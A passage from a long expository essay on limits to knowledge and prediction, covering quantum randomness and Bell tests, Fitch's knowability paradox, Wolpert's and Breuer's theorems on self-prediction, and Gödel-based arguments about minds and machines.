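For 200 steps this is about 0.012, so the fact could raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to at most about 50.6%. Adding steps brings this limit arbitrarily close to 50%. The argument requires that the probabilities of Alice's results not depend on which direction Bob picks, a condition Colbeck and Renner derive from free choice.

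This part covers results that are equally likely according to quantum theory. Colbeck and Renner extend it to unequal odds by splitting the likelier results into smaller, equally likely ones, but this step is disputed. Landsman's *On the Colbeck–Renner Theorem* (2015) proves the theorem rigorously but needs three additional technical assumptions, two of them only for unequal odds. Quantum theory satisfies them, but a rival theory might not. Lin's *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics* (2025) argues that the splitting step is circular, and that quantum theory is guaranteed to give the best predictions only when a result is certain or all results are equally likely. Lin cites mathematical models by GianCarlo Ghirardi and Raffaele Romano that predict better in other cases while agreeing with quantum theory on average.

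Those models show that the theorem may be weaker than its title suggests, but nobody has found the extra information they would require. The more secure part of the result applies to questions with equal odds, such as whether the radioactive atom will decay within one half-life, but not to whether it will decay in the next minute.

### Bohmian mechanics

Louis de Broglie proposed a deterministic version of quantum theory in the 1920s, and David Bohm developed it in 1952. In this theory, now called Bohmian mechanics, particles always have exact positions, and the wave function guides their motion. The exact starting positions of the particles in a radioactive atom and its surroundings determine when the atom decays. The theory can still reproduce the results of Bell tests, because a measurement on one entangled particle can instantly affect another, however far away it is.

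Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí argue in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty* that no instrument could reveal the positions precisely enough to predict the decay. In a typical Bohmian universe, particles with the same wave function are spread out according to the probabilities that quantum theory gives. An instrument that locates a particle more precisely also changes its wave function to match, so an observer never knows more about the position than the wave function implies. The paper calls the resulting limits on knowledge "sharp, precise, and irreducible". An intellect like the one Laplace imagined, looking at such a universe from outside with complete data, could predict everything in it, but nobody inside could get that data.

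Colbeck and Renner say that Bohmian mechanics violates their assumption of free choice. Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, object that this confuses free choice with the absence of faster-than-light influences. Their objection seems right about the ordinary meaning of freedom. In Bohmian mechanics, an experimenter can choose a measurement in any way they like, even if the choice instantly affects a distant particle.

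Supporters of the theory also disagree about how fundamental the limit is. *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* (2019) argues that it results only from the present state of the universe, much as a heat engine can't run in a room where everything is at the same temperature. If some particles were spread out differently, anyone with access to them could violate the uncertainty relation. Nobody has found such particles, but if this view is correct, the limit isn't a law of nature and finding them could remove it.

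### Many worlds and superdeterminism

Hugh Everett's many-worlds view, from 1957, rejects the assumption that each measurement has only one result. On this view, the wave function never collapses. It evolves deterministically into branches, and every possible result happens in one of them. Someone who knew the wave function of the whole universe would therefore know everything that was going to happen. There would be no single time of decay for them to know, because a radioactive atom would decay at different times in different branches. They still couldn't say which result they would see, because a different observer would see each result, and all of those observers would share the same past.

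Superdeterminism denies that the experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of the particles. Everything has a common past, so earlier events might have determined both the choices and the measurement results. A value of S above 2 would then show only that the pairs used for each average weren't typical. Colbeck and Renner accept that nobody can rule this out completely.

A superdeterministic theory would have to explain why very different ways of choosing the measurements are all linked to the particles in just the way that reproduces quantum theory's predictions. Storz and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which humans made the choices instead of random number generators. Someone who accepts such links without an explanation could dismiss almost any experiment, such as a drug trial in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Even if superdeterminism is true,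 nobody has proposed a usable way to read the hidden information and predict a result.

### Random numbers that nobody can predict

Statistical tests can't show that a number was unpredictable, because unpredictability depends on how the number was produced. Kulikov, Storz and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental randomness amplification*, give the example of a published book of random digits. The digits pass every test but would make a terrible secret key, because anyone can read the book.

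A Bell test can provide the missing evidence. As *Extensive search of Shannon entropy-based randomness certification protocols* (2025) explains, a violation limits how well an adversary could guess the results, whatever is inside the devices. For the CHSH test, an adversary who obeys quantum theory can guess one of Alice's results with a probability of at most

1/2 + (1/2)√(2 − S²/4).

When a Bell test gives S = 2, an adversary may be able to predict every result. At S = 2.42, the adversary's chance of guessing a result correctly is at most about 87%, and at S = 2√2 it is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A computer can then condense many partly unpredictable results into a shorter string that is almost perfectly unpredictable.

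In *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) describe a public service they built on this principle. Each run collects 15 million Bell trials in about a minute and produces 512 random bits, which people could use for lotteries or jury selection. In the service's first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded. Several organisations keep linked records of each step, so none can secretly alter the result.

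One apparent weakness of the method is that Alice and Bob already need random choices to run the test. Kulikov and colleagues showed that the method works even if these choices are slightly predictable. They assumed that an adversary could guess each input bit correctly up to 50.75% of the time. Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1986 that no ordinary computation can remove such a bias. Kulikov and colleagues used the imperfect bits to choose the measurements in 1.34 billion trials, then combined the results with more imperfect bits. The output was 45,025,658 unbiased bits, with a one-in-a-trillion chance that the procedure had failed. They can't prove that their input bits were good enough, though their tests were consistent with this.

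The guarantee applies to every adversary bound by the stated physics, including a superhuman AI with a quantum computer. It also assumes that Kavuri and colleagues can trust their measurements of time and distance and the equipment that records the results. A superhuman AI that couldn't calculate the next 512 bits might still be able to tamper with that equipment.

### A quantum limit that physicists passed

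Some limits that looked as firm as the uncertainty relation applied only to one method of measurement. Gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO, in the United States, use laser light to track tiny movements of heavy mirrors. Jia, Xu and colleagues, in *Squeezing the quantum noise of a gravitational-wave detector*, explain the so-called standard quantum limit on such measurements. Measuring a mirror's position to within Δx disturbs its momentum by at least ħ/(2Δx). After a time t, this has moved a mirror of mass m by an unpredictable amount of about ħt/(2mΔx). A very precise first measurement therefore spoils the next one, and the best compromise is

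Δx = √(ħt/2m).

For a 40-kilogram mirror and measurements a hundredth of a second apart, this is about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton.

*Quantum limits in interferometric measurements*, a theoretical paper, reports that people generally took this limit to be the "ultimate sensitivity" and proposes a way past it. The limit depends on the assumption that the light's random pushes on the mirror are unrelated to the random errors in reading the mirror's position. If the two are related in the right way, they partly cancel.

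Squeezed light can create this relationship. Physics Today's *Frequency-dependent squeezing makes LIGO even more sensitive* describes squeezing as a trade-off that makes one quantity less uncertain and another more so. The same squeezing that helped LIGO detect high-frequency waves made low-frequency ones harder to detect, so engineers added a 300-metre cavity that adjusts the squeezing for each frequency. In 2024 Jia and colleagues reported that quantum noise in one of LIGO's detectors was up to about 30% below the standard quantum limit between 35 and 75 hertz. They had to infer this by subtracting other noise about twice as large.

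The detector still obeys the uncertainty relation, which follows from quantum theory, so no instrument can violate it unless the theory is wrong. The standard quantum limit depended on an assumption about how people would make the measurement, just as some resource limits hold only until someone finds a better algorithm.

### If quantum theory is wrong

Physicists expect to revise quantum theory eventually, if only to combine it with gravity, and a new theory could change the uncertainty relation. The unpredictability of Bell test results depends less on quantum theory, because it follows from correlations that people have observed. Colbeck and Renner note that their chain argument uses quantum theory only to predict that the required correlations exist.

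Suppose an adversary can use unknown physics, restricted only by the rule that nobody can send signals faster than light. In the CHSH test, this adversary can guess one of Alice's results with a probability of at most 3/2 − S/4. For S = 2.42 this is about 90%, compared with 87% for an adversary who obeys quantum theory. At the quantum maximum of S, it is 79% instead of 50%. The guarantee is weaker, but longer chains of measurements can bring the figure closer to 50%. *Quantum cryptography beyond quantum key distribution* describes a way to share secret keys that relies on the ban on faster-than-light signals without assuming that quantum theory is valid. *Realistic noise-tolerant randomness amplification using finite number of devices* describes a way to produce random bits on the same basis.

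These guarantees would fail if faster-than-light signals were possible, or if the choice of measurements were never even approximately free. The case for the radioactive atom depends more heavily on quantum theory, because watching an atom decay isn't a Bell test. It relies on the assumption that the theory describes atomic nuclei as accurately as it describes entangled electrons and circuits, which physicists have so far found no reason to doubt.

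## Fitch's paradox and predictors inside the world they predict

Some truths cannot be known, for reasons unrelated to physics. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that if there is a truth nobody ever knows, there is also a truth nobody could know. Other results concern predictors that are part of the world they predict, and hold even if that world is deterministic.

An anonymous referee sent Fitch the proof in 1945, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002). Sixty years later Joe Salerno found out that the referee was Alonzo Church, one of the two originators of the Church–Turing thesis. Fitch needed the proof only to repair a theory of value. In 1976 Colin McGinn, who later wrote about cognitive closure, and W. D. Hart rediscovered it, and philosophers took it to refute verificationism, the view that every meaningful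 statement can be verified.

### The proof

Presumably nobody counted the hairs on Cleopatra's head at the moment she died, and nobody will ever know whether the number was even or odd. Suppose it was even, and call this fact E. Then the following statement is true:

E, and nobody ever knows E.

But nobody could know it, as these steps show:

1. Suppose that someone, at some time, knows the whole statement.
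2. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So this person knows E, and also knows that nobody ever knows E.
3. Whatever someone knows is true. So nobody ever knows E.
4. But this person does know E, which is a contradiction.

None of these steps depends on any facts about Cleopatra, so knowing the statement is impossible, not just unlikely. The same argument works for any truth p that nobody ever knows. So if it were possible to know every truth, there could be no such p, and for every truth there would be someone who knows it at some time. In symbols, let Kp mean "someone knows p at some time" and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". The proof shows that if

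p → ◇Kp

holds for every p, then so does

p → Kp.

The proof assumes very little about knowledge. Robert Nozick rejected the principle in step 2, but Timothy Williamson and Mark Jago have found versions of the proof that don't need it. Other versions are about rational belief instead of knowledge.

Raleigh points out in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?* that people can still know that they don't know whether something is true, and that some truths are unknown. If nobody ever finds out whether the number of hairs on Cleopatra's head was even or odd, then either "the number was even, and nobody ever knows it" or "the number was odd, and nobody ever knows it" is true, but nobody can know which.

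The proof threatens the view that inquiry could in principle discover every truth. Charles Sanders Peirce and Michael Dummett arguably held versions of this view. Williamson calls the result an embarrassment to such theories, not a paradox, because common sense never implied that every truth is knowable. Others find it paradoxical that such a short proof could turn "every truth can be known" into the absurd claim that every truth is known by someone.

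### Restricting which truths must be knowable

Neil Tennant proposed in 1997 that every truth is knowable unless knowing it would involve a contradiction. This restriction excludes Fitch's statement but still covers E, since someone could have counted the hairs. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig objected that the only reason for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant replied that the restricted principle is still worth arguing about, since a realist thinks some truths may be unknowable because of their subject matter, not just their logical form. This is a good reason to be interested in the restricted principle, but Tennant thereby concedes that the original one is false.

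Williamson tried to show that Tennant's principle leads to a contradiction anyway. Let p be "there is a fragment of Roman pottery at that spot", and let n be the number of books actually on Williamson's desk. The argument uses the statement "p, and if anyone ever knows p, then n is even". If p is true and nobody ever knows it, the statement is true, because its "if" condition is never met. If someone could know the statement, there is a possible situation in which they know p and n is therefore even. But n stands for a particular number, such as 13, and any number is even in every possible situation or in none. So n is even. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" shows that n is also odd, which is a contradiction.

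Tennant answered that the principle never covered one of the two statements. If n is 13, then anyone's knowing the first statement would imply that 13 is even, which is a contradiction. This answer works only if "13 is even" counts as a contradiction of logic and not just a falsehood of arithmetic.

Dummett's 2001 restriction is stricter and requires only "basic" statements to be knowable. The truth of compound statements depends on their parts, so "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true, whether or not anyone could know both together. Fitch's statement is compound, so it can be true and unknowable. Tennant objected that this also removes the guarantee of knowability from many compound statements that people clearly can know.

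### Changing the logic

Intuitionists identify truth in mathematics with the existence of a proof, and they do not infer a statement from the denial of its denial. Williamson pointed out in 1982 that, without this step, Fitch's proof doesn't establish that every truth is known by someone. It shows only that if p is true, it can't be that nobody ever knows p. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) argues that this removes the problem entirely, because the paradox arises only when one reads the intuitionist's principles in classical logic.

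The weaker conclusion is still hard to accept for ordinary facts. It implies that if nobody ever knows that the number of Cleopatra's hairs was even, then it wasn't even, and likewise for odd. So an intuitionist who accepts the knowability principle can't say that nobody will ever know either way, since the number would then be neither even nor odd. Philip Percival made this objection in 1990. The intuitionist can say that not every question gets an answer, which in this logic doesn't imply that any particular question lacks one. That may be reasonable in mathematics, but Cleopatra's hairs existed whether or not anyone could prove it.

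Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, keeps classical logic but denies that joining two propositions always produces another proposition. Fan takes propositions to be things a mind can grasp, and some combinations of graspable propositions may not be graspable. The principle that every truth is knowable then need not apply to "p, and nobody ever knows p". This argument would be more convincing for very long combinations. The statement about Cleopatra is easy to understand, and we have to understand it to see that nobody could know it.

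Other recent work examines how much the proof must assume. In 2020, Weng Kin San proposed what may be the logically weakest version, which applies to other notions besides knowledge. Zachary Goodsell, John Hawthorne and Juhani Yli-Vakkuri argue that the proof fails when Church's higher-order logic is combined with his theory of propositions, but they offer two new arguments against verificationism that they say still work in that setting. *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths* (2023) constructs a formal logic for the two notions in its title and finds that there are unknowable truths.

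### Knowing what is actually so

Dorothy Edgington suggested in 1985 that someone in a different possible situation could know what is true in ours. For example, a servant who had counted Cleopatra's hairs might know that in our situation, where nobody counted them, the number was even and nobody ever knew it. This involves no contradiction, because the servant is in one situation and knows something about another.

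Williamson objected that the servant would have no way to single out our situation. When the servant says "actually", the word refers to the servant's own world, and nothing in our world can affect that world. Edgington later replied that the two worlds can share a history up to the moment when the servant starts counting. The servant could then think, "If I hadn't counted, the number would still have been even, and nobody would ever have known." That is a natural thing to know, but history could have gone countless ways if the servant hadn't counted, and the thought doesn't pick out the one that happened in our world. So it is doubtful that the servant knows the same truth that we can't know.

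### Learning that makes a statement false

Johan van Benthem and other logicians have studied the paradox using dynamic logic, which represents learning as an event that changes what people know. Suppose a barber truthfully tells Ann, "You have an even number of hairs, and you don't know it." Ann then knows the number is even, so the statement has become false. She can know that it was true a moment ago, but not that it is true now.

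In 2012 Hans van Ditmarsch, Wiebe van der Hoek and Petar Iliev showed that, in a logic of this kind, people can always find out whether a given statement is true. This doesn't show that every truth is knowable, because Ann finds out that the statement is now false, not that the original truth held.

The dynamic reading explains statements about what someone knows now, but Fitch's statement is about what anyone ever knows. If an archaeologist worked out next year that the number of Cleopatra's hairs was even, "nobody ever knows E" would have been false all along, rather than becoming false at that point. Changing the tense therefore helps Ann, but it doesn't help anyone know Fitch's statement.

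There is still no consensus on whether the proof is flawed. Most of these replies do not dispute its steps but replace the claim that every truth is knowable with a weaker or different one.

### Which knowers the proof covers

Fitch's proof shows that, for any group G of knowers, no member of G can know "p, and no member of G ever knows p". The proof doesn't rule out someone outside G knowing it.

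Suppose a machine outlives humanity, counts the craters on a distant moon and finds an even number. It could then know the statement "the number is even, and no human ever knows it", which no human could know. If humans were still alive, the machine would need to be sure that none of them would ever find out. It also couldn't share the statement with them, because a human who learned that the number is even would make the statement false.

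Even a human with perfect memory and unlimited speed couldn't know the statement, so this limit on humans doesn't come from the weaknesses of human minds. There are also truths of the form "p, and no machine ever knows p", which a human might know but no machine could, however intelligent.

If G includes every knower, the limit is formal. Nobody can know "p, and no knower ever knows p", not even a superhuman AI. But this doesn't prevent the AI from learning about any subject. It could count the craters itself, and Fitch's statement about their number would then be false. Unless knowers eventually learn every truth, some statements of this kind will be true, but the proof doesn't identify any important question that knowers can't answer.

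The choice of group also affects what the knowability principle implies. *Quantum epistemology and constructivism* (2020) derives the result for each agent separately and reaches the even less believable conclusion that every agent knows every truth.

In a related paradox, due to Lloyd Humberstone, if each truth is known to at least one member of a finite group, then one member knows every truth. To see why, suppose that humanity, treated as one knower, doesn't know p and an AI doesn't know q, although both are true. Then "p and q" is a truth that neither knows. Fan's restriction on combining propositions would block this argument too. Without it, humans and machines could know every truth between them only if one side knew every truth alone.

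Raleigh derives a further limit for all physical knowers of any species, past, present or future. The argument concerns the question "Can we identify a specific scientific question that nobody will ever answer?" Suppose we knew that nobody would ever answer it. Since it is itself a question about the world, we would have identified an example, and we would know that the answer is yes. We would then have answered the question, which is a contradiction. So even if nobody ever does answer it, nobody can know that. Raleigh notes that the argument assumes the question is genuine and not one that later science will reject as confused.

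### Predictions that defeat themselves

Suppose a computer has to announce whether Ann will press a red button or a green one, and Ann has decided to press whichever button it doesn't name. The announcement is bound to be wrong. This doesn't depend on free will, because a simple circuit could do the same by turning a lamp off when the computer predicts "on", and on when it predicts "off". The program D in Turing's diagonal argument likewise does the opposite of what H predicts. A more intelligent computer might foresee exactly how Ann would respond to each announcement, but either announcement would still be wrong.

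Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in classical physics a calculating machine can't predict everything about its own future, partly because it can't have complete, up-to-date information about itself. Donald MacKay made a related argument about people. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of your brain what you will choose in ten minutes. Believing the prediction would change your brain, so a prediction that would be correct if you never heard it might be wrong if you believed it. MacKay concluded that no complete description of your future brain could be correct both if you believed it and if you didn't.

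*Is there paradox with infinite space?* calls this an argument against a predetermined universe, but self-defeating predictions are possible in such a universe. If the scientist wrote the prediction down and kept it secret, it could be right every time.

Forecasters can often publish a prediction and still be right if they allow for its effect. Suppose they announce that a fraction x of drivers will use a bridge, some drivers avoid it as a result, and the fraction that uses it is 0.8 − 0.5x. The forecast is correct if x = 0.8 − 0.5x, which gives x ≈ 0.53. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) criticises an earlier claim that a prediction can't account for its own effect on the person who hears it, on the grounds that engineers who design control systems routinely solve such problems. Ann's case is different because she has only two options and always picks the one that makes the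 announcement false.

### Wolpert's theorems

Wolpert also proved limits on prediction that hold even if no one hears the prediction or reacts to it. They apply to what he calls inference devices, which are anything that someone can set up to address a yes-or-no question and that then gives an answer, such as a scientist with a telescope or a computer running a forecast.

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. The device is part of the universe, so both its setup X and its answer Y depend on which history u is the real one. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that

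whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

So if Γ is tomorrow's weather, the device must have one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "will it rain?", another for "will it snow?", and so on.

No device can infer its own answer. If the question is "will you answer no?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. The same problem arises with questions about the physical state of the world. In a deterministic universe whose laws also work backwards, like Newton's, let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the device answers "yes" at 11 o'clock. Suppose we ask the device at 10 o'clock whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it answers "yes", the universe will be in H, and if it answers "no", the universe will be outside H, so both answers are wrong. Wolpert concludes that Laplace's intellect, if it were part of the universe, could not reliably predict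 everything. More time or computing power wouldn't help, and neither would including the right answer in the device's program, because the answer stops being right if the device gives it.

A second device might still be able to infer the first one's answers, but two devices can't both infer each other if they are independent, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Wolpert (2017) gives a clearer account of this theorem in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*.

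Suppose Bob and Alice could each infer the other's answer. Bob would then have a setup that guarantees he answers "yes" exactly when Alice does. Alice would have a setup for the question "is Bob answering no?", which guarantees that her answer is the opposite of his. Because Bob and Alice are independent, both could use these setups in the same possible history. Their answers would then have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

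One of them can succeed, however. Wolpert's example is a grid in which every square contains a purple particle and a yellow one, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setup is a choice of row, and its answer is the direction of the purple particle. The yellow device's setup is a choice of column, and its answer is the direction of the yellow particle. Suppose the two particles match everywhere in one row and are opposite everywhere in another. The purple device can use these rows to infer the yellow device's answer. But every column crosses both rows, so no column contains only matches or only opposites. The yellow device therefore can't infer the purple device's answer.

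The theorems hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even for devices that can compute more than a Turing machine. Among devices that are all independent of one another, at most one can infer the answers of all the others. Several independent AIs therefore couldn't all be guaranteed to predict one another, however intelligent they were.

These results rule out only a guarantee of being right about every question. Bob and Alice might still predict each other correctly in nearly every case that comes up. Wolpert also shows that for any single quantity there is some device, at least in the mathematical sense, that infers it, so the theorems don't make the weather or a rival's next move unpredictable in itself. The results also require Bob's and Alice's setups to be independent. If Bob's setup restricts how Alice can be set up, they may be able to infer each other.

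### Breuer's theorem on self-measurement

An observer also can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, as Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, deterministic or not.

Suppose a robot is in a room with a coin, and its memory records that the coin shows heads. Someone could then turn the coin over without changing the robot's state. The room as a whole would be in a different state, but the robot could not tell this from its memory. Looking again would update the record, but the coin could then change again. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that, in the classical case, the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole system.

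The argument assumes that the rest of the system can change while the observer stays the same. If the laws of physics made it impossible for the coin and the record to differ, the robot could read the coin's state from its own memory. A reliable instrument comes close to this, so the theorem doesn't prevent the robot from having very good evidence about the coin.

More intelligence or memory wouldn't remove the limit, because whatever state a larger memory was in, some part of the rest of the system could still differ without affecting it. A second observer outside the room could check whether the robot's record matched the coin, but would face the same problem with any system that included both the room and that observer. Breuer also shows that observers can't measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system, such as those from entanglement, although someone else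 might be able to.

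## Arguments that Gödel's theorem limits machines or physics

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about formal systems. Some philosophers and physicists have used them to argue that no machine can match the human mind, that physics can have no final theory, or that the universe can't be a computer simulation. If the argument about minds were sound, incompleteness would limit every AI but not humans.

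### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that minds can't be machines. In outline, the argument is:

1. Suppose some machine can establish every truth of arithmetic that a human mind can.
2. The machine has a definite number of starting assumptions and types of operation. One can write these down as axioms and rules, so the machine's output consists of the theorems of some formal system F.
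3. Gödel's method produces a sentence G that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, F can't prove G, so the machine can't produce it.
4. A human can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The human can therefore do something the machine can't, so the mind isn't that machine. The same argument works against any other machine.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically must follow some finite rule, and Lucas applies Gödel's method to that rule too. Turing had already objected that this shows a person outdoing only one machine at a time, and that another machine could produce the missing sentence. Lucas replied that a single difference is enough to show that the mind is not that machine. He accepted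 that machines might outdo human minds in nearly all other respects, so even a sound version of his argument would allow for an AI far better at mathematics than any person.

### How anyone could know that the sentence is true

The mistake is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this conditional, so the machine can produce it too. A human has to know that F is consistent to assert G outright.

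Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so accept its Gödel sentence. But a machine that uses ZFC can prove that sentence too. Lucas's argument requires humans to know that the system capturing everything they can prove is consistent, and nothing in Gödel's theorem suggests that they know this.

Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960. Lucas admitted that "there is no absolute proof" of the machine's consistency, but he still defended the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes several of his defenses. One is that an inconsistent system proves every statement, while people don't believe everything and try to remove the contradictions they notice in their beliefs. However, a machine could also correct contradictions it found, and people may have some that they never notice. Lucas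 also suggested that we must assume our own consistency in order to think at all, but this wouldn't show that we are consistent.

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a mind could be a machine whose program is too complicated for it to understand. Such a machine would have a Gödel sentence that it could not write down. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might help construct the sentence, but someone would still have to find out whether the program was consistent.

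Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example of how hard it can be to tell whether a formal system is consistent. Adding the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom produces a system that is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. In 2018 nobody knew whether it was, so nobody could see that the system's Gödel sentence was true. A general ability to tell which formal systems are consistent would also solve the halting problem, which no machine can do. Anyone who assumes that humans have this ability has therefore already assumed that humans aren't machines.

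The philosopher C. H. Whiteley, in a reply also called *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), thought Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley is known for the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas could consistently assert it, it would be false. Anyone else, including a computer, can assert it easily. This doesn't show that Lucas has a different kind of mind from everyone else, and a machine's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence doesn't show that machines differ in kind from human minds either.

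### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human thought depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, and suggested that they involve quantum gravity in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells.

Penrose's first argument, more cautious than Lucas's, is that mathematicians don't find truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, agrees, but notes that they might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose thought this implausible. He reasoned that an algorithm for mathematics would consist of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would surely recognise each one as valid, because they wouldn't rely on rules they found dubious.

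Chalmers objects that this works only for programs built from explicit axioms and rules. A simulation of a whole brain would also produce mathematical statements but contain nothing that looked like an axiom. Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but a single rule might then be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it was valid. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman praised Penrose's explanations of difficult ideas but found technical errors in the logic. Penrose accepted some of the corrections but thought the main argument survived them.

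Penrose's second argument doesn't require anyone to inspect the algorithm. In Chalmers's simplified version, it runs:

1. Suppose I know that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "F captures my reasoning". Since this axiom is true, F′ is sound too.
3. I can therefore conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
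4. F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But F′ should be able to prove anything I can conclude from the supposition. This is a contradiction, so the supposition is false.

This would show only that nobody can know which formal system captures their reasoning. That would still be remarkable, because neuroscientists could then never discover the algorithm behind human mathematics. Chalmers thinks the mistake is the claim in step 2 that I know my own reasoning is sound. He uses an argument suggested by Daryl McCullough to show that this claim leads to a contradiction even if F is left out.

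Gödel's coding method provides a sentence S that is true exactly when I don't firmly believe it. If I believed S, I would also believe that I don't believe S, because that follows from S. But I would be aware that I do believe S, so my beliefs would contradict each other. I can work this out, so I know that if my beliefs are consistent, I don't believe S, and S is true. If I am also certain that my beliefs are consistent, I will come to believe S, and my beliefs will then be contradictory.

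The argument assumes that I can do basic arithmetic and keep track of my own beliefs, but not that I am a computer. A mind that worked by some uncomputable process would face the same contradiction, so Penrose can't attribute it to the assumption that the mind is a machine.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examined Penrose's second argument formally. The argument needs a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth, and such a notion can easily produce paradoxes such as "this statement is false". Koellner found that the argument is invalid in DTK, a formal system that handles such statements. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejects by restricting them to statements of arithmetic, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive.

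### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas and Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or some problems of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable, or both. A problem is absolutely unsolvable if no proof the human mind can conceive would settle it. The argument concerns an idealised mind that has unlimited time and memory and never makes mistakes.

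Let K be the set of all arithmetical statements that this mind can prove. If no machine can list exactly the statements in K, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine can, its output consists of the theorems of a formal system, and all of them are true because the mind makes no mistakes. By Gödel's first theorem, this system leaves out some true statement. The mind can't prove that statement, because it isn't in K, and can't refute it, because it is true, so the statement is absolutely unsolvable.

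Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. Wilfried Sieg notes that Gödel claimed as early as 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians, and that he tried again in 1972 to argue for the mind's superiority. But Gödel never thought he had proved it. He saw that some machine might list exactly the statements in K, though we could never know both which machine it was and that it worked correctly. If we knew both, we could prove that its output was consistent, which the machine can't prove.

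Later results confirm that this possibility is coherent. Koellner describes a formal system, EAT, that makes generous assumptions about the idealised mind, such as that it knows every truth of basic logic, including ones with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Gödel's disjunction is provable in this system. William Reinhardt proved that the assumptions are consistent with the mind being a machine, and Timothy Carlson proved that they are even consistent with the mind knowing that it is a machine. But the mind can't know which machine it is, just as someone can know that one of a million lottery tickets will win without knowing which.

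It is also hard to prove that absolutely unsolvable problems exist. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, a calculation could find a counterexample. A proof that no human mind, however idealised, could ever settle the conjecture would therefore show that it is true, which would settle it. So nobody can prove that a problem of this kind is absolutely unsolvable. The argument doesn't apply to harder kinds of problem, but Koellner shows that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction.

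Gödel thought that both halves of his disjunction counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, he argued, it can't be reduced to the brain, which seems to be a machine with finitely many parts. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, he argued, mathematics can't be a human invention, because a creator must know everything about what it creates. The second inference is doubtful, because programmers often write programs without knowing whether the programs will halt.

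The disjunction doesn't compare actual mathematicians with actual AI systems. In 1983 the philosopher Boyer pointed out that a person produces only a finite amount of output in a lifetime, which someone could in principle program into a machine. Lucas replied that the argument concerns what a mind could do, not what it does before it dies. That reply is fair, but it means the argument is about an idealized mind that has never existed.

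### An accurate, trusted AI

A recent theorem about AI has a similar structure. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that may answer a question or abstain by replying "don't know". They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trust a system if all of them assume that it is accurate.
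- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can meet all three definitions. An accurate and trusted system must fail on some problem that people can easily solve.

The proof for one task, checking whether a program halts on every input, uses a program Q. Q takes two inputs, a program P and a supposed record of the AI system analysing P. It checks every step of the record. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, Q runs P on the same two inputs and returns an output different from P's. Otherwise, Q stops immediately.

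If the AI is accurate, Q always halts, because it runs P only when the AI has correctly found that P halts on every input. But an accurate AI can't conclude that Q halts on every input. If it did, someone could give Q its own text and the record of the AI's analysis. Q would then keep running itself on the same inputs forever, so the AI's conclusion would be wrong. An accurate AI therefore has to abstain, even though anyone who trusts the AI can prove in a few lines that Q always halts.

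Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other tasks. In a version with a time limit of T steps, a program queries the AI on whether the program itself will halt within the limit, and halts only if the answer is no. If the AI answers no too quickly, the program halts in time, so the answer is wrong. An accurate AI therefore has to abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps, but a person who trusts its accuracy can work out at once that the program won't halt in time.

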